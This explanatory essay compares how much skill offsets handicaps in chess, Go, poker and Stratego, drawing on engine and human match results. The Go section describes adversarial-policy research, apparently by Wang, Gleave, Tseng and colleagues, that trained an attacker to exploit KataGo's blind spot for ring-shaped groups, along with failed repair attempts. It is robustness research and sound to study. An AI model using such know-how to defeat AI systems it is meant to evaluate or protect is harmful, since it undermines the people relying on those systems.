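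Still, the effect of time is much too large to be chance. Over 60 moves, 90+30 gives a player 24 times as much time as 3+2, or about 4.6 doublings. If thinking time accounts for the whole difference, each doubling of the human's time is worth roughly 110 to 130 points. Kaufman has suggested that a three-minute game between two people needs about twice the handicap of a slow classical one. This is consistent with the effect of time, because players with more time, like stronger players, make fewer mistakes, and an extra piece is worth more to them.

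Extra thinking time may matter more against the odds bots. A commenter on the LeelaPieceOdds data believed that Maia, the human-like network used in training, does not account for the time control. If so, the bot plays as if someone with two hours will make much the same mistakes as someone with three minutes, and it will set traps that a player with plenty of time sees through.

We can also use the rook-odds figures to guess about queen odds. Going from 5+3 to 90+30 is almost four doublings of thinking time. If those doublings lower the queen-odds bot's break-even rating by as much as they seem to lower the rook-odds bot's, it would fall from about 2,350 to somewhere near 1,900 on the FIDE scale. A grandmaster rated 2,500 would then score about 97%. This only extrapolates from one handicap to another, but it suggests the Effective Altruism Forum post was right that the grandmaster would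 easily win a classical game.

### What an engine gains from more search

Leela moved at blitz speed in Jerusalem, so it gave its opponents a time advantage as well as a rook. How much this weakened Leela depends on how quickly an engine improves with more search.

Braun (2026) measured this in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* for a small AlphaZero-style program trained in two and a half days on eight graphics processors. The program played Stockfish 13, which was set to a fixed number of nodes per move. Each rating in the table comes from a 100-game match and is on an engine scale, not a human one.

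| Searches per move | Elo | Gain per doubling since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 41 |

Without search, the program plays the move its network rates most likely, and it loses almost 1,600 points compared with its best result. That is more than Komodo lost when it played itself a knight down. With 100 searches per move, the program recovers half of the difference. After that, each tenfold increase helps less than the one before, and the last adds only 137 points. The gains shrink partly because the program explored several lines at once at the two largest settings, which saves time but makes the search slightly worse.

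Others treat the gain as constant. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for measuring research progress, takes a rule from the Stockfish project in which

Elo gain = 143 × ln(increase in speed)

This comes to 99 points for each doubling and 329 for each tenfold increase. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes the same general pattern, in which Elo rises in proportion to the logarithm of computing power. The paper adds that chess engines beyond a certain strength can already beat any human, so with equal material, more computation no longer changes who wins.

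Extra computation can still change the result at odds. If we treat the percentages of wins in Joshi's queen-odds experiment as scores, going from 100 to 800 nodes with search-contempt added about 50 rating points per doubling, and going from 800 to 20,000 added about 44. These gains are less than half of what the Jerusalem comparison suggests for humans, so giving both sides more time should favour the human.

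Engine tests point weakly in the same direction. When Stockfish gave a knight to three engines rated around 2,900, quadrupling the time for both sides reduced Stockfish's score from 45% to 40%. Two of the three opponents did better with every increase in time, but the third, Crafty, did not. With 600 games at each speed, the overall drop could be due to chance.

If Leela had spent as long on its moves in Jerusalem as its opponents were allowed, it would have searched roughly 24 times as much. At 45 points per doubling, that would have added about 200 points and raised its performance rating without a rook from 2,321 to a little over 2,500. No one has tried this, and Joshi's figures come from queen odds against a fixed program.

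## Go: handicap stones and a blind spot that weaker players can exploit

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Stones don't move once placed, but a player can capture a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points is safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins by a margin counted in points.

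Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the great professionals, 4–1 in 2016. Top players no longer expect to beat the best programs on even terms. The strongest publicly available program is KataGo, an open-source project led by the American computer scientist David Wu.

### Handicap stones and komi

Black moves first, which is an advantage, so in an even game White receives compensation points called komi, usually 6.5 or 7.5. In a handicap game, the weaker player takes Black and starts with two or more stones on the board, traditionally up to nine. According to *Go handicaps*, a student who can't beat the teacher with nine stones still has fundamentals to learn.

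Amateur ranks are based on the same system. In *Table*, antti (2020) explains that a difference of one rank means a handicap of one stone, whereas chess players have to remove pieces in a way that seems arbitrary.

We can convert stones to points with a simple rule. Let k be the number of points that moving first is worth. A player who gives up the first move goes from k points ahead to k points behind, so a whole extra move is worth about 2k. Black with n handicap stones has the first move and n − 1 extra ones, which gives

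Black's head start = (2n − 1) × k

If k is about 6, two stones are worth 18 points, three are worth 30 and four are worth 42. These values are approximate because a stone's value depends on the other stones on the board.

Komi allows even finer adjustments, since players can change it one point at a time, while the smallest material handicap in chess is a pawn. A chess player with an extra piece can trade pieces until the extra one decides the game, but a Go player who is 18 points ahead has to keep most of those points until the end.

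### Shin Jin-seo's match at two stones

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul with a two-stone handicap. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) calls it the first official series win by a human against KataGo under these conditions. Shin earned a bonus of 50 million won (over $30,000) for each win, so he had a strong incentive to win.

Shin Jin-seo had chosen the handicap himself. He explained that humans can't win an even game but that three stones would favour him (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*).

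Shin also had much more time than KataGo. He had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns, so it used at most 50 minutes in any game. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* says it could reportedly examine 26,000 variations in those 20 seconds. KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 gaming graphics cards, if DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*, a machine-written news brief, is correct.

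Broadcasters' programs estimated that Shin started 18.5 points ahead. The table shows how much of that lead KataGo won back. The last column divides that amount by the number of moves Shin made, roughly half the moves in the game.

| Game | Moves | Shin's final margin | Points KataGo gained | Gain per Shin move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 245 | −28.8 (resigned) | 47.3 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 290 | +4.5 | 14.0 | 0.10 |
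| 3 | 221 | +11.5 | 7.0 | 0.06 |

From this start, Shin could lose about 0.15 points per move to KataGo and still win a 250-move game. KataGo gained 23 points a game on average, slightly more than the head start. But over two thirds of the total gain came from the first game, whose final margin was affected by a last gamble Shin made when he was already behind.

In that game, KataGo's second move was an unusual approach to one of Shin's corner stones. Shin thought it might have been a mistake worth about a point, but it made a month of preparation useless. He kept most of his lead until the middle of the game, then fell behind for the first time when he tried to split White's stones on his 103rd move.

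International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that in the second game, Shin steered into a long, well-studied opening sequence that settled about a quarter of the board in 53 moves. This left KataGo fewer places to create complications. He had promised to avoid fights, but he started one in the centre after checking that he had enough time to calculate it, and won it. In the third game, his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%.

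The same estimates had given him a 99% chance of winning at the start of the first game, which he lost. Like Stockfish's evaluations, they are for games between equally strong players, so they overstate the chances of a weaker player who starts ahead.

### Could KataGo give three or four stones?

A commenter on titotal's chess post claimed that KataGo on consumer hardware could give the world's best players three or four stones and have an even game. KataGo's developer replied that two stones was closer for the best players at tournament speeds, though he could believe three or four against somewhat weaker professionals or in extremely fast games.

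The Seoul match fits the developer's estimate better. If Shin had a 20% chance of winning each game at two stones, he would win at least two out of three about 10% of the time; with a 10% chance, he would do so about 3% of the time. Three games can't rule out that KataGo is the favourite at two stones, and Shin's comments suggest it may be. He said beforehand that he had never won a practice game at that handicap against a similarly strong program, and afterwards that he wasn't confident of beating KataGo consistently.

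Earlier games against less dominant professionals better support the commenter. In *Have the new AI-inspired patterns influenced the way handicap games are played?*, a contributor to the Online Go forum points to a series of videos in which Yoonyoung played KataGo, mostly at three stones, and lost every game. The same post mentions a win by Choi Cheolhan at two stones. It doesn't give the time controls or hardware, and someone who posts an impressive win may leave out the losses.

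Before the match, some analysts guessed that Shin might need as many as six stones. By the rule above, that is a head start of about 66 points, and the result makes it very hard to believe that a player of his level would need so much. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commentated on the match, thought that even three stones would have been difficult if professionals had not spent ten years training with AI. Shin also studied KataGo for months beforehand, while KataGo was not specially prepared for him. Chess players have likewise prepared for bots that never adapt and beaten them.

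### How KataGo trains for unequal games

KataGo learns by playing against itself. In some of these games one side gets up to eight times as much search as the other, and both sides have this information. The side with more search learns to aim for positions where a shallower search often goes wrong, while the other learns to prefer simple positions, where searching less does little harm.

Both sides use the same neural network, which limits what the stronger one can learn. If the stronger side finds a trick that works too well, the network also learns to recognise it when playing the weaker side, and the trick stops working. The stronger side is left with general skill at exploiting its search advantage. KataGo also plays some training games with handicap stones, or with komi adjusted to make the game fair, so handicap positions are more familiar to it than queen odds are to Stockfish.

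The Leela odds bots trained against human-like networks that don't improve when they lose, so a trick that works on these networks keeps working. The bots can then use it against people who make the same mistakes.

KataGo's developer considered its training for unequal games fairly minor. Positions that are difficult for a search-limited KataGo tend to be difficult for weaker humans too, but the training includes nothing about the mistakes most people share. From watching games, he was fairly confident that professionals and top amateurs are better than KataGo at giving more than six stones to much weaker players, even though KataGo is stronger in normal play. He said that anyone building a strong handicap bot should start by modelling human play from the millions of games available online.

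Shin, KataGo's opponent, noticed the same limitation, saying that it seemed "too perfect" and didn't take desperate risks when it was behind. KataGo's odd second move in the first game was the kind an exploitative player would make, giving up a point to take a prepared opponent out of his plans, but there is no sign that KataGo chose it for that reason.

The two-stone result therefore probably underestimates the handicap a Go program could give. In chess, training on odds games made engines the favourites against grandmasters at knight odds in fast games. Similar training might not help as much in Go, where professionals would have hours to think.

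### An opponent trained only to beat KataGo

KataGo also loses to players who are far weaker than Shin and get no handicap. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It won 97% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo much stronger than the best humans, though amateurs can easily beat the program they trained.

The researchers had a randomly initialised network, the attacker, play against a fixed copy of KataGo. They trained the attacker only on its own moves so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies instead of assuming the best ones. The researchers could run that network on any position but had no access to its internal parameters. Search-contempt does much the same for Leela, using a network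 that predicts human replies.

An untrained attacker would lose every game to full-strength KataGo and have little to learn from. The researchers therefore started it against early versions of KataGo, which the developer had published, then switched to later versions and gave KataGo more search as the attacker's results improved.

Their first successful attacker exploited the scoring rules. It got KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead on points, and the game ends when both players pass. This won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing so early and trained another attacker, which found a much more serious weakness.

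The second attacker wins by capturing a ring of stones. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker first builds a small group, which KataGo surrounds. The attacker then surrounds KataGo's stones, which form a closed loop with the attacker's stones both inside and outside. KataGo has many chances to save the loop but doesn't detect the danger. For most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the attacker captures the loop.

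More search helped KataGo surprisingly little. The attacker won 97% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 search visits per move. With 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. No three Elo ratings can produce such a circle, because the formula always makes the higher-rated player the favourite. KataGo's rating describes how well it does against people and programs that play ordinary Go, but it predicts almost nothing about games against an opponent that aims for one particular mistake.

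### A person learns the method

Kellin Pelrine, an author of the paper and a strong amateur, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the method without a computer's help. *Human games*, part of the project's website, reports that he beat JBXKata005, then the strongest bot available on the Go server KGS, in 14 of 15 games. In the game he lost, he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He also won six of nine games against Leela Zero, another strong Go program.

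Pelrine even won after giving JBXKata005 nine handicap stones, a head start of about 100 points by the rule above. Wang and colleagues say that a human professional with nine stones would be practically certain to beat any opponent, human or computer. Shin needed an advantage of 18.5 points to beat KataGo by playing well. Because Pelrine knew the blind spot of a related bot, he could give it more than five times that advantage and still win.

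Pelrine's wins also show that the method doesn't depend on exact knowledge of the opponent. He had not seen inside the KGS bot, and nobody had trained an attacker against it. The method worked by hand against several other engines, including, according to *Vision transformer*, the closed-source programs FineArt and Golaxy. The computer attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, did less well against other programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A human who understands why the ring works can adapt to an unfamiliar program more easily than a network that has trained against only one.

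### Attempts to repair the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions where an opponent was building a ring. The original attacker soon stopped winning. The researchers then trained the attacker further against the updated versions, and it won 47% of 400 games against a May 2023 version using 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair on later versions and tried two others. In one, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. Each new version of KataGo usually beat all the earlier attackers, but the final attacker still won often.

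The other attempt used a different type of network. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs used convolutional networks, which build up an assessment of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large loops. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a transformer, the kind of network used in large language models. It reached roughly the level of top professionals but had the same weakness.

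The table gives the share of games that the attackers won.

| Target | More search or less | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 (no repair) | Moderate | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Moderate | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | High | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | High | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | High | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | High | 65,536 | 78% |

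The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the research group's own summary of the work. The attackers differ from row to row, so the rise from 27% to 56% could reflect a better attacker rather than a weaker version of KataGo.

All the attackers in the table use some form of ring. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that exploits an unrelated weakness. In this "gift attack", KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits. It works less well when KataGo searches more, because the mistake is only two or three moves deep.

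The repairs had some effect. One new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the version from the nine-round experiment, beat that version in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Defending against a known, unchanging attack took little computation, but small changes to the ring, which make little difference to a human defender, were enough to make KataGo misjudge it again.

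KataGo's developer attributes this to the huge number of possible rings, which differ in size, in what lies inside them and in how many empty points remain next to each group. Ordinary fights between large groups are just as varied, but KataGo trains on millions of them. Rings hardly ever appear in games between copies of KataGo, and what it learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over well enough. Since changing the network type didn't help, Tseng and colleagues also suspect that self-play is part of the cause. An opponent with the same blind spot has no reason to build a ring, so self-play seldom exposes the mistake.

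As of 2026, nobody seems to have shown that the problem is solved. KataGo released stronger transformer-based networks that summer. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, says they misread complicated fights less often but doesn't mention rings. The earlier experiment gives no reason to expect a transformer to fix the weakness by itself, although Tseng and colleagues say a much deeper one might.

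Shin's victory doesn't settle the matter either, since the match reports describe him protecting territory and winning an ordinary fight. KataGo reportedly examined about 26,000 variations per move in Seoul. If these correspond to visits, that is less than half the search the May 2024 version used when it lost most of its games to the ring attack.

### What it took to find the weakness

The LessWrong post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* bases its conclusion on the fact that strong human players can beat the best programs by exploiting this blind spot. One commenter called the framing misleading because the humans were using a strategy that a KataGo-style training program had found with a significant amount of computation.

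The commenter has a point. The attacker that discovered the ring used about 2,200 days of computing on a single data-centre graphics card, or 14% of what KataGo's training had required. It played against a copy of KataGo that never changed, and it could lose as often as necessary. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo heavily for about three years, since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the weakness.

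But a weakness needs to be found only once. Pelrine could then learn it from game records and beat programs that neither he nor the attacker had trained against. A match between Shin and KataGo measures the difference in their ordinary playing strength, which a two-stone handicap roughly offsets. It doesn't show that a much weaker player with the right information could win from 100 points behind.

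KataGo also cannot learn during a match. It uses the same network in every game, however many rings of stones it has lost, while novices can learn to defend against the attack from a short explanation. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program while an opponent is still looking for a weakness. The opponent would then no longer have the fixed program that made the original search possible. Whether people could get similar access to a more general AI is a separate question.

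## Poker: what skill is worth when cards are hidden and luck intervenes

In chess and Go, both players see the whole board and there are no dice or cards, so a program that is much better than its opponent wins almost every even game. Poker players can't see each other's cards, and in a single hand the deal usually matters more than skill. Since 2016, programs have beaten professionals at no-limit poker, where players choose how much to bet, but luck affects the results so much that it took thousands of hands to show that the programs were better.

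### Rules and units

Most of the research uses heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker. Each player gets two private cards, and a round of betting follows. The dealer then turns up five public cards, three at once and the others one at a time, with another round of betting after each step. A player can fold and give up the pot, match the opponent's bet, or raise it by as much as their whole stack of chips. If neither player folds, the one who can make the better five-card hand wins the pot.

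Before each deal, one player must bet a fixed amount called the big blind and the other must bet half as much. They swap roles after every hand. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, or mbb. Someone who folds every hand loses 750 mbb, and professionals consider a win rate of 50 mbb sizable. In the research version, both players start every hand with 200 big blinds, regardless of earlier results.

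### Why players have to bluff at random

Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and all the cards are out. Anna is equally likely to have a winning hand or a worthless one, and she can bet 100. Ben can't tell which she has, and he risks 100 to win 200 if he calls. If Anna bets only when she is winning, Ben can fold every time. If she bets every hand, he can always call. When a third of her bets are bluffs, calling gains him nothing on average:

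1/3 × 200 − 2/3 × 100 = 0

Anna gets this proportion by betting all her winning hands and half her worthless ones, chosen at random. Ben should call half the time, so that her bluffs win 100 as often as they lose 100. Neither can then do better by changing strategy alone, so these strategies are an equilibrium. Anna averages 75 chips a hand.

A player's best play with a worthless hand depends on how she would play a winning one, so a poker program can't consider only the cards it holds. Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player poker, works out how it would play every hand it could have before it acts on the hand it actually has.

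### What an equilibrium strategy gains from mistakes

Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average in a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, if the players alternate seats. Whether it wins depends on which mistakes the opponent makes.

If Ben starts calling every bet, or none, Anna still averages 75. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, call this a frequency mistake, because he makes reasonable choices in the wrong proportions. But if Ben calls with a hand too weak to beat even a bluff, he loses 100 chips to Anna without her having planned for it. Full-size poker offers so many chances for such errors that an equilibrium strategy beats even good players.

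If Ben always calls, Anna can exploit him by no longer bluffing, which raises her average to 100. But if he notices and starts folding every time, her average drops to 50. The Leela odds bots take a similar risk when they rely on a model of human mistakes. The main poker programs avoid this risk because they don't need to take it at equal stacks.

### Learning from regret

Programs approach an equilibrium through counterfactual regret minimisation, in which a program plays against itself, choosing at random at first. After each simulated hand, it calculates what the alternatives to each of its decisions would have earned. An action's regret is the running total of how much better it would have done than the program's actual mixture of actions. In the most common version, the program then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets.

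Suppose the program begins by folding, calling and raising equally often, and that folding would have earned −100 chips, calling 50 and raising 200. The average is 50, so the regrets are −150, 0 and 150, and the program will raise next time. In the next simulated hand, folding would have earned −100 and calling 100, but raising loses 200. Folding was therefore 100 better than raising, and calling was 300 better. The total regrets are now −50 for folding, 300 for calling and 150 for raising, so the program will call two thirds of the time and raise one third.

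Both copies keep adjusting, so each learns to exploit the other's habits. In a two-player game of this kind, the average of all the strategies they have used approaches an equilibrium.

The full game has more than 10^160 decision points, far too many to cover, so older programs solved a simplified version that treated similar hands and similar bets as identical. This left weaknesses as serious as KataGo's blind spot for rings. Moravčík and colleagues report testing four such programs, including top entrants in a 2016 computer competition, against a method that had access to their exact probabilities for each action. The method could beat all four by over 3,000 mbb, four times what they would have lost by folding every hand.

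The next generation of programs, DeepStack and Libratus, recalculated their strategies during play to fit the current situation. The same method found no weakness in DeepStack and lost over 350 mbb to it, though a better search might still find one.

### The matches against professionals

The table gives the main results from the program's side.

| Program | Opponents | Hands | Result (mbb per hand) |
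|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico, 2015 | Team of professionals | 80,000 | −91 |
| DeepStack, late 2016 | 33 professionals | 44,852 | +492 |
| Libratus, January 2017 | 4 heads-up specialists | 120,000 | +147 |
| Pluribus, 2019 | 5 humans at a time, from a pool of 13 | 10,000 | +48 |
| Five copies of Pluribus, 2019 | 1 human at a time, 2 in all | 10,000 | +32 |

DeepStack has by far the largest margin, but it faced weaker opposition. Its opponents played online over four weeks, only the top three won prizes, and 22 of the 33 didn't finish the 3,000 hands requested. DeepStack won by an estimated 394 mbb against the 11 who did. Brown and Sandholm also point out in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that these professionals did not specialise in the two-player game.

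Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus played four poker specialists for 20 days. The specialists shared a $200,000 prize pool, most of which depended on how well each did compared with the others. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, Libratus finished $1,766,250 ahead in chips.

Unlike KataGo, Libratus changed during the match. Each night it picked about three opening-round bet sizes that its four opponents had used often and its strategy covered badly, and calculated better responses to them. These changes mostly brought its strategy closer to an equilibrium and did little to exploit the players' errors.

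Pluribus won at six-player tables, even though an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees against losing in games of that size. With several players there may be many equilibria, and if each player follows a different one, the combination may not be an equilibrium. Pluribus's basic strategy took eight days to compute on one server, which Brown and Sandholm estimated would cost about $144 at cloud prices.

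### How many hands it takes to see skill

Treating the hands as independent, Brown and Sandholm calculated that a player with no edge would have had a 0.0002 chance of matching Libratus's result. That probability, over 120,000 hands, implies a standard deviation of about 14 big blinds per hand. This typical swing on one hand is nearly a hundred times Libratus's average win of 0.147 big blinds. DeepStack's results imply a standard deviation of up to 26 big blinds, so swings can be larger against other opponents.

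Over n hands, the better player's average win grows in proportion to n, but the typical swing grows only with the square root of n. With a standard deviation of 14, the better player's chance of being ahead is roughly as follows.

| Hands | Edge of 50 mbb | Edge of 147 mbb |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 64% | 85% |
| 120,000 | 89% | 99.99% |

A common test for ruling out luck is whether the expected lead is at least twice its standard error. To meet it, a match must last (2 × 14 / 0.147)² hands, or about 36,000. With an edge of 50 mbb, it must last more than 300,000 hands.

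Researchers reduce these numbers with a method called AIVAT, which removes some of the luck from the score. Suppose a professional wins 100 big blinds because the last card completes a flush, but the average result over all possible last cards was a win of 10. AIVAT subtracts the other 90. It makes a similar correction for the program's own random choices, because the researchers know their probabilities. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) explains another way the method removes luck. The opponent can't see the program's cards and would have acted the same whatever they were, so the method can average the result over every hand the program might have held.

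These corrections average out to zero, so they don't favour either side. In the tests in *AIVAT* (2016), they cut the standard deviation to a third, so a tenth as many hands give the same certainty. The size of the reduction depends on how well the method estimates the value of each situation. With DeepStack's own estimates, the standard deviation fell by 85%, enough to show that DeepStack was better than 10 of the 11 professionals who finished their 3,000 hands.

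The evaluation of Pluribus also required AIVAT. Even with it, Pluribus's win of 48 mbb against five humans had a standard error of 25, so the evidence that it beats professionals is much weaker than for Libratus.

### Language models at poker

Poker programs have continued to improve. In 2022, GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program that also approximates an equilibrium, beat the 2018 computer champion Slumbot by 194 mbb over 150,000 hands. Provost and colleagues, who work for the company behind it, have since tested language models against it for 5,000 hands each. These models learn about poker from text, without special training. The table shows their results, converted to mbb, and later ones from *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026), in which some models received expert-written advice for each situation.

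| Player | Result against GTO Wizard AI (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with expert advice | −57 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with expert advice | −87 |
| GPT-5.5 | −132 |
| GPT-5.3 | −160 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 |
| Slumbot | −194 |
| Folding every hand | −646 |
| GPT-4 | −1,362 |
| Betting everything on every hand | −3,806 |

GPT-4 lost about twice as much as a player who always folds, while GPT-5.3 lost less than Slumbot had. GPT-5.5 lost to GTO Wizard AI by slightly less than the top professionals lost to Libratus, but this doesn't show that GPT-5.5 and the professionals are equally good, because GTO Wizard AI may be stronger than Libratus was.

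Some of the models' errors were basic. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, usually by mistaking two cards of different suits for two of the same suit. It also varied its actions too little. When it re-raised before the public cards appeared, it nearly always had one of the very best hands, so an attentive opponent could fold. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so the models might lose more to a program that does.

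Lin et al. (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, tried to train a language model to play better. The training improved its style of reasoning but did not make its play accurate enough, so they connected it to a program that calculates equilibrium actions.

In other events, language models played each other. OpenAI's o3 won a five-day contest among nine models, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament*. GPT-5.2 had the highest rating of the 17 models in Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, which covers 20,000 hands at ten-player tables. These results rank the models but don't show how they would do against a strong human.

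Short tests can be badly misleading. In *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026), nine models each played 100 hands against Slumbot. GPT-5-mini won an average of 2.4 big blinds per hand, 16 times Libratus's margin over professionals, while GPT-5 lost 0.7. With a standard deviation of 14 big blinds per hand, luck alone typically moves a 100-hand average by 1.4, so the test can't show which model is better. Even 5,000 hands may not be enough without a correction for luck. GPT-5.4 won 290 mbb per hand in actual chips against GTO Wizard AI, but its score was −178 after the AIVAT correction for luck.

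### A handicap in chips

None of these matches involved odds, and the two-player research format rules out a lasting handicap in chips because it resets the stacks after every hand. We can still estimate what such a handicap would do. Suppose a program with Libratus's edge starts with 100 big blinds against a human with 900, and they play until one of them has all 1,000. Let m be the program's average win per hand, s the standard deviation, B its starting stack and T the total. Then

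chance of winning everything ≈ (1 − exp(−2mB/s²)) / (1 − exp(−2mT/s²))

The formula follows from the fact that exp(−2mX/s²), where X is the program's current stack, stays roughly constant on average from one hand to the next. It starts at exp(−2mB/s²) and ends at 1 if the program goes broke or at exp(−2mT/s²) if it wins everything. Only one probability of winning makes the expected final value equal to the starting value.

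With no edge, the program would win 10% of the time, matching its share of the chips. With m = 0.147, it wins 27% if s is 10, 18% if s is 14, and 14% if s is 20. An edge large enough to beat four of the best specialists decisively over 120,000 hands is far too small to offset a ninefold disadvantage in chips.

The result is very different if the players bet smaller amounts relative to their stacks. The next table keeps s at 14 and varies the total number of big blinds in play.

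| Total big blinds | Program's chance with 10% of the chips | Average length in hands | Share of chips needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 5 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 540 | 33% |
| 10,000 | 78% | 46,000 | 5% |

The last column is the poker counterpart of a break-even rating. With 1,000 big blinds in play, the program could let its opponent start with twice as many chips and still win half the time. With 10,000, it could let the opponent start with about 20 times as many.

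These figures are only illustrative. The formula assumes that hands are independent, that each has the same edge and typical swing, and that the swings are small compared with the stacks. The top row badly breaks the last assumption, since a program with 10 big blinds can lose them all in one hand. In a real game, a player can't lose more than their stack, so the swings would shrink as the program's stack did. Its edge might also change, because the 0.147 comes from games where both sides had 200 big blinds.

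Whatever the exact figures, when luck plays a large part, superior skill counts for much more over many small bets than over a few large ones. A weaker player with more chips should therefore want to raise the stakes and finish quickly, while the stronger player should want a long game in which no single loss can eliminate them.

The stronger player may also be able to refuse large bets. In the GTO Wizard test, the player that bet everything on every hand did worse than all the others, because its opponent could fold weak hands at little loss and wait for a strong one. Large gambles help the weaker player most when the stronger player can't decline them.

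## Stratego, Diplomacy and StarCraft: hidden forces, alliances and economies

In Stratego, a board game about two armies, each side can arrange its hidden pieces in more than 10^33 ways, compared with 1,326 possible hands for a poker player. Diplomacy adds alliances, and the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 add economies that grow during play. Real conflicts often combine hidden forces, alliances and growing economies, none of which exist in chess.

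Nearly all the results for programs in these games come from even starts, so they show expert or superhuman skill with hidden information, but not how far skill can make up for scarce resources. The evidence on that comes from individual games in which a program fell behind, and from games against computer opponents that receive extra income.

### Stratego

Each Stratego player secretly arranges 40 pieces on the four rows nearest them on a ten-by-ten board. The players then take turns moving one piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players see what the two pieces are, and the lower-ranked one comes off the board, or both do if their ranks are equal. The highest rank is 10, but a Spy that attacks the 10 captures it. Bombs never move, and only a Miner can remove them. A player wins by capturing the enemy Flag.

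DeepMind's program DeepNash learned Stratego by playing against itself until it approximated an equilibrium strategy, and it chose its moves without search. It won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon and reached third place in the site's all-time rankings, according to *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022).

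That result looks weaker now. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, point out that most strong players had left Gravon by then, and that DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. In demonstration games at the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who played it beat it.

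Sokota and colleagues built a much stronger program, Ataraxos. One network learned to arrange the pieces and another to move them, over 163 million games of self-play. In a game with hidden information, two copies of a program that keep adjusting to each other can cycle through the same strategies, as players of rock-paper-scissors might. The researchers prevented this by penalising predictable play heavily and allowing large changes to the strategy at first, then gradually reducing both the penalty and the size of the changes.

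Ataraxos also has a third network, trained to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos uses this network to generate plausible arrangements of the enemy army. It plays out its candidate moves in these arrangements, up to 40 moves ahead, and raises the probability of the moves that turn out well. It then picks a move at random using the new probabilities. Each move took about 1.3 seconds. The training cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash.

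Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom many consider the best player ever. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. He knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and keep exploiting it. Another former world champion considered this a large handicap for the program. Niemeijer found nothing like KataGo's weakness with ring-shaped groups, but 20 games is a small sample, and nobody seems to have trained a program to exploit Ataraxos.

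### What hidden pieces are worth

Neither program started a game with pieces missing, but Perolat and colleagues describe a game that DeepNash won after losing a 7 and an 8. After those losses, it still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%. Its opponent had revealed the 10, the 9, an 8 and two 7s, while DeepNash had revealed none of its remaining pieces and had moved only two of them.

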